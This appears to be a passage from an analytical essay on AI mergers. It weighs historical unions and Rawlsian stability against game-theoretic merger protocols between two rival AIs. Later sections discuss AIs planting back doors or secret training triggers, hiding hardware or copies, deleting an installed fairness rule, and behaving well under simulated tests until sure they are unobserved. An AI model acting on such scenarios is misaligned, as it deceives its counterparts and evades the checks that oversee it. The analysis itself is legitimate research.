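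The European Union has much weaker enforcement, since a member can leave by giving notice. Its treaties guarantee every country at least six seats in the European Parliament and allow none more than 96. Germany, with about 19% of the EU's population, has 13% of the seats in the 720-member Parliament elected in 2024. Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, has 0.8% of the seats, so each German member represents more than nine times as many people as each Maltese member.

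Small countries have had this advantage since 1952, when the Parliament's predecessor gave Luxembourg 4 of 78 seats and West Germany 18. Seat allocations have only partly followed population since then. After reunification added some 16 million people to Germany, its seats rose from 81 to 99 in 1994, while France, Italy and the United Kingdom each went from 81 to 87. The later cap cut Germany's seats to 96.

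Germany probably tolerates this because it gives up little compared with what it would lose by leaving. It loses about five percentage points of the seats in one of several institutions, and in another, the Council, most votes require the support of countries with 65% of the EU's population. A seat also isn't a share of resources, for much the same reason that a merger weight isn't. Malta's six members out of 720 can't direct 0.8% of Europe's wealth to their country.

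All such cases have a selection problem. Countries form unions with partners they don't expect to fight, and they can be generous because a breakdown is unlikely. Malta's seats are weak evidence of the terms it would get from a rival that was seriously considering war.

### Unions that failed

Lebanon fits the realist's view better. In 1943 its leaders made an informal pact, which in practice gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims. The ratio roughly followed the 1932 census. The Muslim population then grew faster than the Christian one, but the ratio stayed the same and the government avoided another census. A civil war began in 1975 and lasted 15 years. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end it, gave the two groups equal numbers of seats, although by then Muslims were well over half of the population by most estimates.

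Here a fixed division matched the parties' sizes at signing but failed as those sizes changed. The new division moved only part of the way toward the new sizes, as the nearest-edge rule would suggest. But Palestinian armed groups, Syria and Israel all played large parts in the war, so it's hard to say how much the ratio mattered. Population is also an imperfect measure of strength in a country with many militias.

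The weaker side can also end a union. In 2003 Serbia and Montenegro, the last two republics of Yugoslavia, formed a looser state. Montenegro had less than a tenth of the population and 35 of the 126 seats in the joint parliament. The agreement let either republic withdraw after three years, and in 2006 Montenegro voted to leave. Serbia, which had far fewer seats than its population would justify, let it go. This fits Gauthier's parable better than the realist's prediction, because the member that left was the one that could do better outside.

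### How long constitutions last

The unions that come to mind first are usually the ones that survived. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton avoided this bias in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by studying national constitutions from 1789 onwards, including the many that soon failed. They estimated that half of them last no longer than about 19 years. If the risk of ending were the same for every constitution in every year, only about one in 6,000 would reach the age of the American one. The risk isn't constant, but the United States is clearly a poor guide to what normally happens.

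Elkins and colleagues treat a constitution as a bargain that later shocks can upset. They argue that constitutions last longer when they include more of the groups that could threaten them, are easier to amend, and go into more detail. Amendment lets the parties adjust the terms without throwing out the whole agreement. This counts against fixing weights forever, at least where the parties can still break the deal. Yet the US Constitution, one of the oldest still in force, makes the states' equal votes in the Senate almost impossible to change, so flexibility can't be the whole explanation.

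The 19-year figure also doesn't measure how often terms fail because they don't match the balance of power. Constitutions end through coups, revolutions and foreign conquest, and a new ruler may replace a constitution without changing who gets what. A country can keep the same constitution for decades while ignoring it.

### When the parties themselves disappear

In nearly all of these cases, the parties continued to exist after signing, with their own governments and often their own armies. A merger of the kind Dai described leaves no separate parties. The nearest human equivalent may be the union of England and Scotland in 1707, when a single Parliament of Great Britain replaced the two countries' parliaments.

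The negotiators of the 1707 union between England and Scotland had no obvious way to decide how many seats Scotland should get. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population but was to pay only about a fortieth as much land tax as England. They gave it 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, about a twelfth. England had pressured the Scots by threatening in 1705 to shut out their main exports if they refused to negotiate. The union has lasted 319 years, though rebels tried to overthrow its monarchs in 1715 and 1745. Many of the rebels also wanted to undo the union.

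The union of Scotland and England gives some support to the idea that a merger can outlast the conditions in which the parties agreed to it. But when the Scottish parliament was dissolved, the people it had represented remained. They got their own parliament again in 1999, and 55% of voters rejected independence in a 2014 referendum. Two merged AIs would leave no such population to reopen the question.

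## Rawls on modus vivendi and stability for the right reasons

The realist's agents keep an agreement only while it benefits them. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people can also keep an agreement because they believe its terms are just, and that only this kind of support survives when one side becomes much stronger. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under one constitution for generations. He thought free countries would always contain such differences, since only an oppressive state could make everybody share one doctrine. In *Political Liberalism*, the expanded edition of his book on the same question, Rawls (2005) calls the stability he was looking for "stability for the right reasons".

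### A treaty and a shared principle

Rawls compares two kinds of agreement. He calls the weaker kind a modus vivendi, Latin for a way of living, and his example is a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Sensible negotiators make sure that the treaty is an equilibrium point, meaning that both states know neither would gain by violating it. Each state then honours the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties, but would still pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed. Rawls uses the same term for peace among citizens that rests only on their interests or on political bargaining.

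The realist would agree with all of this. Rawls's equilibrium point is a division inside the self-enforcing range, and his worry about changed conditions is the compliance constraint. If anything, he overstates how fragile a modus vivendi is when he says it depends on a lucky convergence of interests, because the costs of fighting let a treaty survive small shifts in power.

His historical example is sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they accepted toleration, Rawls says, it was a modus vivendi, because either faith would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant. France fits this description. In 1598, after 36 years of on-and-off civil war, the Edict of Nantes allowed French Protestants to worship in many places, and they also kept garrisons in fortified towns. By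 1629 the crown had taken the towns, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. Toleration lasted 56 years after the Protestants lost the means to defend it, so a modus vivendi can outlive the balance of power behind it by decades.

Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. In his model case, some citizens support religious liberty because they believe faith must be free. Others follow Kant or Mill and value autonomy or individuality. The rest have no complete moral system, but think the values of a fair constitution normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. They all support a moral idea, that of fair cooperation between free and equal people, and they support it on moral grounds. The two states in the treaty agree on a list of terms, and only out of self-interest.

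To tell the two apart, Rawls imagines that one group grows until it dominates the others. If it would still keep the terms, it supported them for their own sake; otherwise the agreement was a modus vivendi.

Weithman (2023), in *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism*, explains how strong this support has to be. Rawls wants citizens to have a "regulative" sense of justice, which means that they rule out injustice without weighing its gains against its losses, at least while they think that others do too. An agent that weighs fairness against gain will act unfairly if the gain is large enough. In the table, A has agreed to a share of 0.6, and a fight would take 0.1 off its payoff.

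| What A cares about | A's chance of winning is 0.6 | A's chance is 0.8 | A's chance is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its share | keeps the terms | breaks them | breaks them |
| Its share, plus a bonus of 0.15 for keeping fair terms | keeps | keeps | breaks |
| Its share, but it never breaks fair terms for gain | keeps | keeps | keeps |

The bonus widens the self-enforcing range, but a large enough shift in power still takes A outside it. A passes Rawls's test at every level of strength only if it refuses to break fair terms for gain.

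Rawls therefore accepts the realist's account of bargains based on interest but denies that all bargains are based on interest. He rejects step 2 of the realist argument, that a party keeps an agreement only while it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A realist could reply that a just agent does expect to do better by keeping it, once we count its wish to be just as part of its payoff. But then step 3 fails, because what the agent gets by breaking the agreement no longer depends only on its power. On either account, the shares of such agents don't have to follow power.

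### How a bargain can turn into a consensus

Rawls suggests that a reluctant bargain can grow into a consensus over generations. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration only because the alternative was endless civil war. The bargain can change partly because most people hold their wider beliefs loosely, and haven't worked out whether the principles of their constitution follow from their religion, fit with it or contradict it. They can come to value the constitution because it works, and if they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religious beliefs.

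He also thinks a good constitution helps by fixing the basic liberties once and for all. This takes them off the political agenda, so no group can hope to reopen them when it is stronger. In Rawls's view, a group that won't take them off the agenda shows it is ready to revive the old quarrels in the hope of a better position later. He thinks this kind of renegotiation, which the realist regards as normal, keeps a society insecure.

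Rawls's account depends on a moral psychology in which people can acquire a sense of fairness and act on it. He assumes they will do their part in arrangements they think are fair if they have reasonable assurance that others will too. When others visibly do their part, people come to trust them, and this trust grows as cooperation continues. He adds that it is hard to believe that people are damned once you have cooperated with them on fair terms for a long time.

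The Catholic Church changed in roughly this way. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom, and in 1978 Spain, where most people were Catholic, adopted a constitution with no state religion. A dominant faith had accepted terms it could once have refused, although Spaniards had other reasons to want a new settlement after Franco's dictatorship.

Rawls offers his account as a conjecture. Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, treats the overlapping consensus as an ideal to aim at. He thinks actual democracies have a more limited agreement, which Rawls called a constitutional consensus. Their citizens agree on rights such as free speech but disagree about what they imply.

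### Whether a maximiser could take part

Rawls doubted that utilitarians, who want to maximise total or average welfare, could join such a consensus. A utilitarian supports equal liberties only if they produce the most welfare, which they may not. Suppose three groups each have a welfare of 10 under equal liberties, and silencing one would lower its welfare to 5 and raise the others' to 14. The total would rise from 30 to 33, so a utilitarian with enough power would silence that group. Rawls hoped that utilitarians could still support the liberties as a means to the greatest welfare in the long run. He also worried that citizens who stood to lose from such calculations would distrust them because they are so speculative.

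Alexander's paperclip maker is a much harder case. A utilitarian at least counts the welfare of the people it silences, but a paperclip maker gives thumbtacks no value. Once it is strong enough to take more than its share, it makes more paperclips by breaking the deal. It might keep its agreements to protect its reputation, but Rawls already counts reputation among the interests behind a treaty, and a dominant AI with nobody left to deal with wouldn't need a reputation. The paperclip maker also wouldn't have the loose beliefs that let people grow attached to a constitution before noticing that it conflicts with their doctrine. An agent with an exact utility function can work out at once how much each clause reduces its utility.

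A maximising agent could still keep the terms, though, if the function it maximises included fairness. Since A can never win more than the whole resource, a bonus of 0.4 for keeping to a share of 0.6 means it never gains by breaking the terms, however powerful it becomes. Such an agent would pass Rawls's test in a two-party case. It might still differ from his citizens when there are several agreements, because an agent that maximises the number of fair agreements kept could break one to save two others.

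### Whether self-interest can survive a change in power

Basu (2021) argues in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that Rawls was wrong about democracies based on self-interest. She uses models of self-enforcing democracy by the political scientists Barry Weingast and Adam Przeworski, in which citizens care only about their own advantage.

Her main objection is that Rawls's comparison with a treaty mixes up two kinds of power. States gain and lose strength for reasons outside the treaty, whereas in a democracy the agreement creates governing power and sets the rules for gaining and losing it. Citizens know when they accept the agreement that this power will change hands, so they have already accounted for such changes.

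Przeworski explains that the losers of an election accept the result because they expect to do better over time by competing again than by rebelling. Suppose governing is worth 0.7 per term to a party, opposition is worth 0.3, and rebelling would bring it 0.4 per term on average. If the party gives this term a weight of 0.2 and later terms a combined weight of 0.8, and has an even chance of winning each later election, losing is worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, so it accepts defeat. If its chance of winning later elections falls to one in five, losing is worth only about 0.36, and it rebels.

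The winners also need a reason to hold the next election. In Weingast's account, a government can't break the rules unless enough citizens go along with it, so leaders who expect most citizens to resist won't try. The citizens therefore have to agree on what counts as a violation and resist violations even when somebody else is the victim.

In a simple case, a government needs the support of at least one of two groups and can seize 3 from either group in each period. Resistance works only if both groups join in, and each loses 1 by resisting. When the government seizes from one group, the other saves 1 by staying out. But its partner then won't help it later, and from the next period on the government takes 3 from one of them at random every period. Each group then expects to lose 1.5 per period, which is worth 28.5 today if the discount factor δ is 0.95, much more than the 1 it would lose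 by helping now.

Basu concludes that self-interested citizens have reason to defend each other's rights, accept decisions they dislike and compromise, which Rawls expected only of people with a sense of justice. She borrows the political theorist Danielle Allen's distinction between "rivalrous" self-interest, which ignores the effects on others, and "equitable" self-interest, which gives high priority to preserving the relationship. She doesn't claim that this is the same as Rawls's ideal or better than it.

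Basu's argument answers Rawls on elections but leaves his point about force mostly intact. If rebellion became worth 0.5 per term to the party in the example, the party would rebel after a defeat even if it had a 50% chance of winning each later election. Basu accepts that unforeseen changes can upset the calculation. She adds that the outcome then depends on how citizens expect each other to respond, so they can sometimes preserve the agreement by coordinating.

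Permanent dominance is the other difficulty. In the two-group case, a group with only a 2% chance of being the victim in each period would still help the other, because it would expect to lose about 1.1 by staying out, but a group that was sure it would never be the victim wouldn't help. That is close to the situation Rawls imagines, in which one group comes to dominate and no longer needs anyone's protection.

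Two rival AIs are in a worse position than citizens. The power that matters to them is the power to win a war, which their agreement didn't create. If A breaks the terms, B is already resisting, and there is no other group whose support A needs. Weingast's mechanism might work in a looser merger like the AI Futures Project's mix of American and Chinese copies, but only if copies from both sides resisted violations together, whichever side the violations favoured. If the copies split into their original sides and one bloc could overpower the other without help, that bloc would have no reason to hold back.

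### Defending the modus vivendi

Other philosophers defend the modus vivendi by dropping Rawls's assumption that it rests on interest alone. According to Fossen's *Modus Vivendi Beyond the Social Contract* (2017), their central idea is that peace matters more than justice. John Horton defines a modus vivendi as any settlement that preserves peace and security and that the parties generally accept, whether for moral, cultural, practical or selfish reasons. John Gray argues that people with conflicting values can live together under common institutions without common values, and that no one conception of justice is valid for all of them.

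On Horton's definition, a party to a modus vivendi can be like the A that gives itself a bonus of 0.15 for keeping fair terms. People probably keep most real agreements partly because they benefit, partly out of habit, and partly because they think the terms are decent. This blurs Rawls's contrast between a bargain and a consensus, but it doesn't help the realist, since motives like habit and thinking the terms are decent let an agreement survive a larger shift in power.

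Ferrara objects that Gray's version can't explain why parties of very different strength, such as the United States and San Marino, should both feel bound by an agreement in which their stakes are so unequal. Without an answer, Ferrara thinks, Gray has to fall back on the balance of power. Gray also says that universal human values limit what a modus vivendi may include, since otherwise his theory would approve of any peace, however cruel. Ferrara replies that people can't hold such values merely because it is prudent, so Gray needs the moral motives he hoped to do without.

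Fossen instead objects that Horton and others still picture political order as an agreement between groups, as social contract theorists do. He thinks people usually find themselves already under an authority and face the question "what can I live with?" The agreement picture suits two AIs deciding whether to merge, since nobody rules them yet, but Fossen's question would suit the humans who had to live under a successor they never agreed to.

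### When the parties disagree about what is fair

An agreement based on fairness could still fail if the parties had different ideas of fairness, as when A wants at least 57% and B will give it no more than 53%. Rawls eventually faced a version of this problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that each citizen of a just society would do best to act on a sense of justice if the others did. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Like the realist's self-enforcing agreement, it needs no outside enforcer, but the two differ in what the parties want.

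Rawls later conceded that citizens of a just society would disagree about justice itself. They would hold similar views that all protect basic liberties, give them priority and provide everyone with the means to use them. Weithman argues that Rawls can then no longer rely on a Nash equilibrium, because citizens can compromise or change their minds and would find it very hard to predict what everyone else will do and choose the best response.

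Weithman replaces it with a looser idea from game theory, a set of choices that is closed under rational behaviour. The set contains some of each player's options. It is closed if, whenever a player believes the others will choose from within it, all of that player's best responses are also in it. The players don't have to settle on any one combination of choices.

Suppose A and B prefer different divisions but each regards any A share between 50% and 60% as fair enough. They might renegotiate every year, and the division might drift back and forth, but it would stay in that range if neither side's best response to an offer within it was a grab. The range would look like the self-enforcing range in the linear example, but its limits would come from what the parties think is fair, so the limits wouldn't move if A's chance of winning rose to 0.95.

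Weithman admits that his concept is only a label until somebody shows that people would want to stay inside the set when others do. He suggests that they might if they wanted to live on terms that benefit everyone and that each could reasonably expect the others to accept. *Is Justice a Fixed Point* (2023) moves further away from the idea of a fixed outcome. It describes plausible cases in which a society never reaches a stable conception of justice, and recommends studying whether the society can keep certain general features as its views change.

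### What this would require of an AI

Rawls wrote for countries with centuries of democratic practice, whose citizens already share some ideas about fairness. He contrasts them with the society that the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes faced. Hobbes appealed to people's fear of death and desire for a comfortable life because he saw nothing else that the warring factions had in common. Two rival AIs that have just met are more like those factions than like Rawls's citizens, and they may not even share a fear of death.

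Rawls might also have been wary of merging. He accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or constantly troubled by civil war, and he looked for principles for a confederation of states. But civil war requires regions and peoples that can rebel, and a merged agent would have none unless its parents survived in some form.

To keep the terms of a merger for Rawls's reasons, A would need an idea of fairness that it could apply to them. It would have to care about fairness enough to keep the terms even when breaking them would serve its other goals better, including after it became dominant. According to *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons*, citizens also have to fit their sense of justice into their wider beliefs. For a paperclip maker, this would mean wanting paperclips only on fair terms.

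A would also need to trust B. Suppose A would never cheat for gain but would fight rather than let B cheat it. A gets 0.6 under the agreement, 0.1 if B makes a permanent grab, and an expected 0.5 from fighting now. A then keeps the agreement only if it is at least 80% sure that B will keep it too. By the same reasoning, B must be about 67% sure of A. Two fair agents could therefore still fight because neither could tell that the other was fair.

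Philosophers call this the assurance problem, and Rawls faces it with human citizens. He hoped they would reassure each other by arguing about politics in terms everyone could accept, which he called public reason. *In Search of a Stable Consensus* discusses critics who think this can't work, since people can say the right things without meaning them. It proposes that citizens could rely on what they know of each other's communities, but concedes this solution is fragile when some people are unreasonable.

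If AIs could solve the problem, moral support would avert some of the preventive wars that Powell described. Suppose again that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and that B would get 6 in total by fighting now. Waiting is worth 8 to B if A keeps to 60-40 after the shift, and 2.3 if A takes all it can. B will therefore wait if it is at least 65% sure that A means to keep its word. Only A, the rising side, needs a sense of justice for this to work, but B has to be able to recognise it.

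A weak party has the same reason to keep the terms whether or not it thinks they are fair, so it is hard to tell whether it accepts them as fair. In the 1550s, French Protestants were persecuted for heresy, while Geneva, where Protestants held power and their leader John Calvin lived, burned the theologian Michael Servetus for the same offence. If A and B are rival AIs, B could look at A's code, or run a copy of A in a simulated world where A had already won. But a capable A might suspect that the world was a simulation and behave well until it was sure that it wasn't.

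### Whether an installed sense of justice would count

A and B might agree to build a sense of justice into themselves before merging. This might give them stability for the right reasons or only an imitation of it.

Rawls's test is whether a party would keep to the terms if it became dominant, and whether it supports them on their own merits. Neither depends on where its motive came from. People don't choose their upbringing either, and Rawls thought they acquire a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions. He also allows for support that starts as prudence, since his account of toleration begins with people who accepted it only to avoid war. Gauthier's agents likewise adopt a disposition to comply because it benefits them.

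But Rawls wanted free agreement, by which he meant agreement that people endorse after reflection. An AI built to uphold whatever terms it received would be merely obedient. Changing the terms would show the difference. If A would defend a 99-1 division obtained by threat as firmly as a 60-40 division that both sides had thought fair, it isn't motivated by fairness. If it objected to the 99-1 division and kept the 60-40 one, it would be much closer to Rawls's citizens.

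You could also ask whether A would keep its fairness if it could edit itself. A paperclip maker with an added rule against breaking agreements has a reason to delete the rule, because it would make more paperclips without it. Rawls's citizens, as Weithman describes them, take steps to preserve their sense of justice. An AI that did the same for its own fairness would have a good claim to stability for the right reasons, even if engineers had built that fairness in. If it stayed fair only because it couldn't remove the rule, it would be under a binding commitment, which is a different way of making terms last.

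No agreement covers every case, so even someone who only wanted a merger to last has a reason to prefer an AI that cares about fairness to an obedient one that would never object to the terms. If the successor discovers a new source of energy that the terms don't mention, an AI that cares only about the letter of the agreement can take all of it, while one that cares about fairness has a reason to share it.

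A and B would still have to agree on which standard of fairness to install while fighting remained an option. Neither would accept a standard that gave it less than it expected from fighting, so power limits which standards they can adopt. If both then really hold the standard they chose, A's chance of winning could rise to 0.95 without changing either's share.

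## How a binding merger would be carried out, and where it could fail

A binding commitment is one that its maker can't undo, even if the maker's interests change. An AI would be bound in this way if it couldn't remove its own sense of fairness. Two AIs can also bind themselves by merging, because neither can change its mind once both have given everything to a successor and shut down. Proponents usually describe four steps: the AIs agree on a design for the successor, build it somewhere both can watch, move their resources to it a little at a time, and then shut themselves down.

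*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a similar merger. In one of its endings, an American and a Chinese AI design a common successor, supposedly to enforce a peace treaty. The two countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run only the successor, and retire the old AIs at the same time. The story gives few details about the hard part, which is how each AI makes sure the other isn't cheating.

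### Agreeing on the design

To settle the terms, each AI has to know what the other wants and how strong it is, and each has reasons to mislead the other. If they set the weights directly, one AI could get a bigger share by inflating the utilities it reported. They can prevent this by agreeing on shares first, as Treutlein advises.

Lies about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose A has a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 but works only if B doesn't know how it works. A wants a bigger share, and B wants proof. While A watches, B could build a device that checks A's evidence, commits B to a bigger concession if the evidence holds up, and reveals nothing else to B. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives conditions under which agents that can reveal secrets on terms like these reach efficient agreements without a mediator. But if A asks for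 this procedure, B learns that there is a weapon to look for.

The design also assumes that each AI has a utility function to contribute. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody has written down their goals as a formula. Two such AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and train the successor to maximise a weighted average of the two judgements. But those parts might be too entangled with the rest to separate, and even a good copy could be dangerous. Suppose the copy of A's judgement rates a million possible futures and gets only ten badly wrong. If one of those ten gets the highest rating, a successor working for A would choose it.

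Alternatively, the successor could keep A's whole network and consult it about how to use A's share. A would then survive in some form, though with no resources of its own to fight with.

### Building it where both sides can watch

Each side now has to check that the successor matches the design and that the other side hasn't added a back door, a hidden way of taking control later. This may be easier than checking an existing AI, as Dai expected, but they have to check the chips and software tools as well as the code. If they train the successor instead of writing it, they also have to check the training data, which could teach it to obey a secret signal.

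Either side could gain a lot from a back door. Suppose the deal gives A 0.6 of the resource and B 0.4, while a war would give them 0.5 and 0.3. If A's back door worked, A would get the whole resource, but if B found it, there would be war. A then does better by being honest only if B would find the back door more than 80% of the time. B would gain 0.6 from a working back door, compared with 0.4 for A, so A would have to find B's back door more than six times in seven for honesty to be B's better choice.

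### Handing over the resources

The AIs can reduce the risk by moving their assets in stages, but only if the successor can already defend itself. Suppose strength comes entirely from assets, and A starts with 0.6 of them and B with 0.4. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight, and each side loses 0.1 from war, as before. Both AIs hand over their assets to the successor at matching rates, and one attacks after some have moved.

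| Part of the assets already moved | A's payoff if it attacks and the successor fights back | B's payoff if it attacks and the successor fights back | A's payoff if it can seize what has moved | B's payoff if it can seize what has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A quarter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Three quarters | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

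If the successor fights whoever breaks the deal, attacking becomes less attractive with each instalment of assets it receives. If the successor is only a store of assets that an attacker can seize, B gains by attacking once a sixth of the assets have moved, and A gains once more than a quarter have. So the AIs need to switch the successor on before they transfer much to it.

The two AIs don't have to match each other's instalments exactly. Suppose A transfers assets first, and neither side can use what it has moved until the whole transfer is complete. A then has less to fight with, so B's chance of winning a war rises. But because of the costs of war, B gains by attacking only if A has moved more than 0.2, a third of what it started with.

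A shift of power during the transfer matters most near the start. Suppose A finds a way to double the strength of the assets it still holds. If nothing has moved yet, A's chance of winning rises to 0.75, and it will attack because war is worth 0.65 to it. Once slightly more than a tenth of the assets have moved, A no longer gains by attacking, provided the successor fights on B's side. An AI that expects such a discovery therefore has a reason to prolong the negotiations, and its rival has a reason to hurry.

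### Hidden reserves and copies

Either AI could hide some hardware or a copy of itself before the transfer. An AI can prove that it has a file by producing it, but it can't prove that it has no other copies. A copy with no hardware can't do much, so hidden hardware is the bigger danger.

A reserve that gives A a 5% chance of overthrowing the successor, but lowers A's payoff by 0.01, is worth only 0.04 to A if a failed rebellion leaves its goals with nothing. But if the successor keeps serving A's goals with 0.6 of the resource even after a failed rebellion, rebelling is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.61 to A, slightly more than the 0.6 it gets by keeping the deal. A rule that cuts A's share by 0.02 after a rebellion would be enough to deter it. The parents could write this rule into the successor, and it would work even after they had shut down, because the effect on A's goals is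 the deterrent.

But if the docked share goes to B, B gains by planting a hidden copy of A for the successor to find. B may have A's code, since the two read each other's code when they negotiated. The successor could waste the docked share instead. B would then have no reason to frame A, but it would also have less reason to help look for A's real reserves.

Each AI might also want to be the last to shut down. This matters less if the transfer went well, because neither AI then has anything to fight with and the successor can switch off both.

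### Who acts as the third party

Dai wanted a trusted third party to check on the AIs, but there is none when only two are left. In the staged procedure, the successor gradually takes over this role. It doesn't need anyone's trust at first because it holds so little.

No referee oversees the AIs while they build the successor, so they need methods that work without one. Each side could inspect the successor with its own instruments and hold one of two keys, both needed to start it, so that it runs only if both sides are satisfied. This arrangement protects against a cheat only if at least one side detects it. It also lets either side stall, which benefits an AI that expects to grow stronger.

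### Commitment by readable source code

The AIs could also use their own code to make promises that depend on each other. In game theory, this idea goes back to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

The handover can serve as an example. Suppose each AI either hands over its assets or secretly holds them back, with these payoffs for A and B:

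| | B hands over | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| A holds back | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without commitments both hold back and end up at war.

Suppose both submit the same program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, hand over. Otherwise, hold back." The texts match, so both hand over. If A submits anything else, B's program holds back and A gets at most 0.5, less than the 0.6 it gets by going along. If B deviates, it gets at most 0.3 instead of 0.4. Neither gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Patient players can get the same result by meeting repeatedly, but a merger allows only one meeting, which is enough for these programs.

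Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with finitely many players and moves. Every player submits the same program, which contains each player's part of the agreement and a punishment for each player who might deviate. He proved that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

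This model still depends on a hidden third party to guarantee that the program B reads is the one A will run. Tennenholtz has a shared computer run the programs, but he notes that the computer isn't necessarily the authority that carries out their decisions. If A's program decides to hand over A's assets, something still has to transfer them.

The matching rule is also fragile. If A's engineers add one comment to the code, the texts differ and there is no merger. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. These programs respond identically to any two programs that behave alike. But if each program runs the other, neither ever finishes. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without running the other in 5% of cases, so that the chain of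 simulations ends after 20 steps on average. In a merger, each AI would then run a 5% risk of handing everything to an AI that cheats.

A program could also look for a proof. Researchers have studied one called DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies will cooperate, rather than get stuck waiting for each other, if they may use long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The statement "both copies cooperate" meets this condition because each copy cooperates as soon as it finds a proof.

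### Which shares the AIs could commit to

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) works out what conditional promises can achieve in general. Such promises can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. To avoid this, each player in the model picks a commitment device that responds to the other player's device, not to the move that device makes. In a divorce, for example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else, so both spouses do well to hire one.

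Each player may also play the game without committing. Even so, Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with finitely many moves, commitment devices can sustain every feasible division of the payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

In their fight-or-relinquish game, if one player fights and the other gives up, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give up, neither gets anything. Each player can guarantee at least 2 by fighting, and the theorem allows any split of 10 that gives each at least 2 on average, including 5 each. But getting 5 each requires a shared random draw to decide who fights. If the players randomise separately, the best equal result is about 3.1 each, because sometimes both fight or both give up.

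The players can make the draw without a referee. Suppose each player's device contains a digit, and the last digit of their sum decides who gives up. A player who picks its digit at random knows that the other can't bias the result. If one player won on six of the ten possible digits instead of five, the odds would be 60-40. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, for which a share below 60% is worthless, could use this kind of draw. The loser's device would make it accept the result.

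Neither A nor B can be held to less than it expects from war, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The theorem therefore allows any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range that Fearon found without binding commitments. If both have square-root utilities and war costs nothing, A's share can be between 0.36 and 0.84, which corresponds to a merger weight for A between 0.43 and 0.70. The theorem doesn't single out the weight in this range that matches power.

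The range of equilibrium shares widens if one side can do something worse to the other than fight. Suppose B has a weapon that would leave A with only 0.2 whatever A did, and B's device will use it unless A accepts B's terms. A share as low as 0.2 for A is then an equilibrium. So the terms can reflect how much harm a party can do, which is different from its chance of winning.

### When the commitments clash

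Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee a deal, because both AIs may have committed to demanding too much. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants choosing between three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's principal (the person it works for) and 1 to the other's. The second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, nobody gets anything. If each expects the other to give way to a firm demand, both insist on their favourite slot and no meeting takes place.

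DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a renegotiation routine to each program. Each program first works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the result would be wasteful and both routines name the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they stick to their demands. This renegotiation happens before anybody acts on the demands, so it doesn't reopen a signed deal.

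They prove that a player never expects to lose by adding such a routine, provided it is sure that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The two routines could still name different improvements, so in a more flexible version each program lists the outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one that is on both lists. On similar assumptions, each player can then count on at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game that is 1 each, so both players would do at least as well as if they met at the third time.

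This guarantee adds almost nothing for a merger. One efficient outcome gives A everything, and another gives B everything, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is 0. Even if they consider only the divisions that neither would reject in favour of war, the lowest payoffs are 0.5 and 0.3, the same as they would get from war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their guarantee can't be strengthened in general, because players with reasonable-looking beliefs can end up with only the minimum.

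A and B might do better with an improvement that is easy to think of. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory and instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. This would give A 0.6 and B 0.4 on average, which is the division the realist predicts. But A and B would choose it because it is the obvious substitute for the war, and a 55-45 split would improve on fighting just as much.

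### What one AI can find out about another

All these results assume that each side reads the exact program the other will run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a program receives only a belief about the other program, which may not identify it. The paper proves that if both sides can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, and nobody randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the handover game, both AIs then hold back.

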